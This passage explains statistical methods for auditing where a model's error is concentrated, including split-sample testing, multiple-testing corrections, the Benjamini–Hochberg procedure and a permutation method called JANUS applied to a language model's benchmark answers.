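Even if a group is described correctly, the error measured for it during the search is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the plug-in estimate of worst-class error is. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) suggests splitting the data in two. The tester uses one part to find groups, for example with a regression tree, which divides people by a series of simple rules. The tester then uses the other part only to test those groups.

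Splitting the data also reduces the correction for multiple tests. With the simplest correction and an overall significance level of 5%, testing all 34,716 groups in Subbaswamy and colleagues' full search on the same data would require a p-value below 0.00014% for each group. Testing only 15 groups on fresh data would raise that limit to 0.33%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false reports among the reported groups, rather than the chance of any false report. For 15 groups and a limit of 10%, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 10%/15, the second with 2 × 10%/15, and so on. The tester reports every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends this procedure for flagging individual groups.

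In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested how well such checks work in practice. Their method, JANUS, starts with a list of properties, such as whether a question is long. It shuffles each property's yes-or-no values among the examples to see how large a difference in error can arise by chance. If the property's actual difference exceeds a threshold based on these shuffles, it must then be at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out examples.

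The researchers applied JANUS to a language model's answers on three tests. On one they had built themselves, the model's error was 65% on questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. On the other two, both public benchmarks, an existing search program found groups with high error, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties the researchers had chosen to test.

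When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of trials on the benchmark with the most properties, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same held-out check.

A group can also go unconfirmed because there are too few examples. In simulations with 75 examples for the search and 75 for the check, JANUS confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time.

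A usable description of a failing group also lets researchers collect more examples of it. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' study, the model performed worst on patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. The researchers found more such patients in other hospitals' records, and adding them to the training data improved the model's AUC both for that group and for patients overall.
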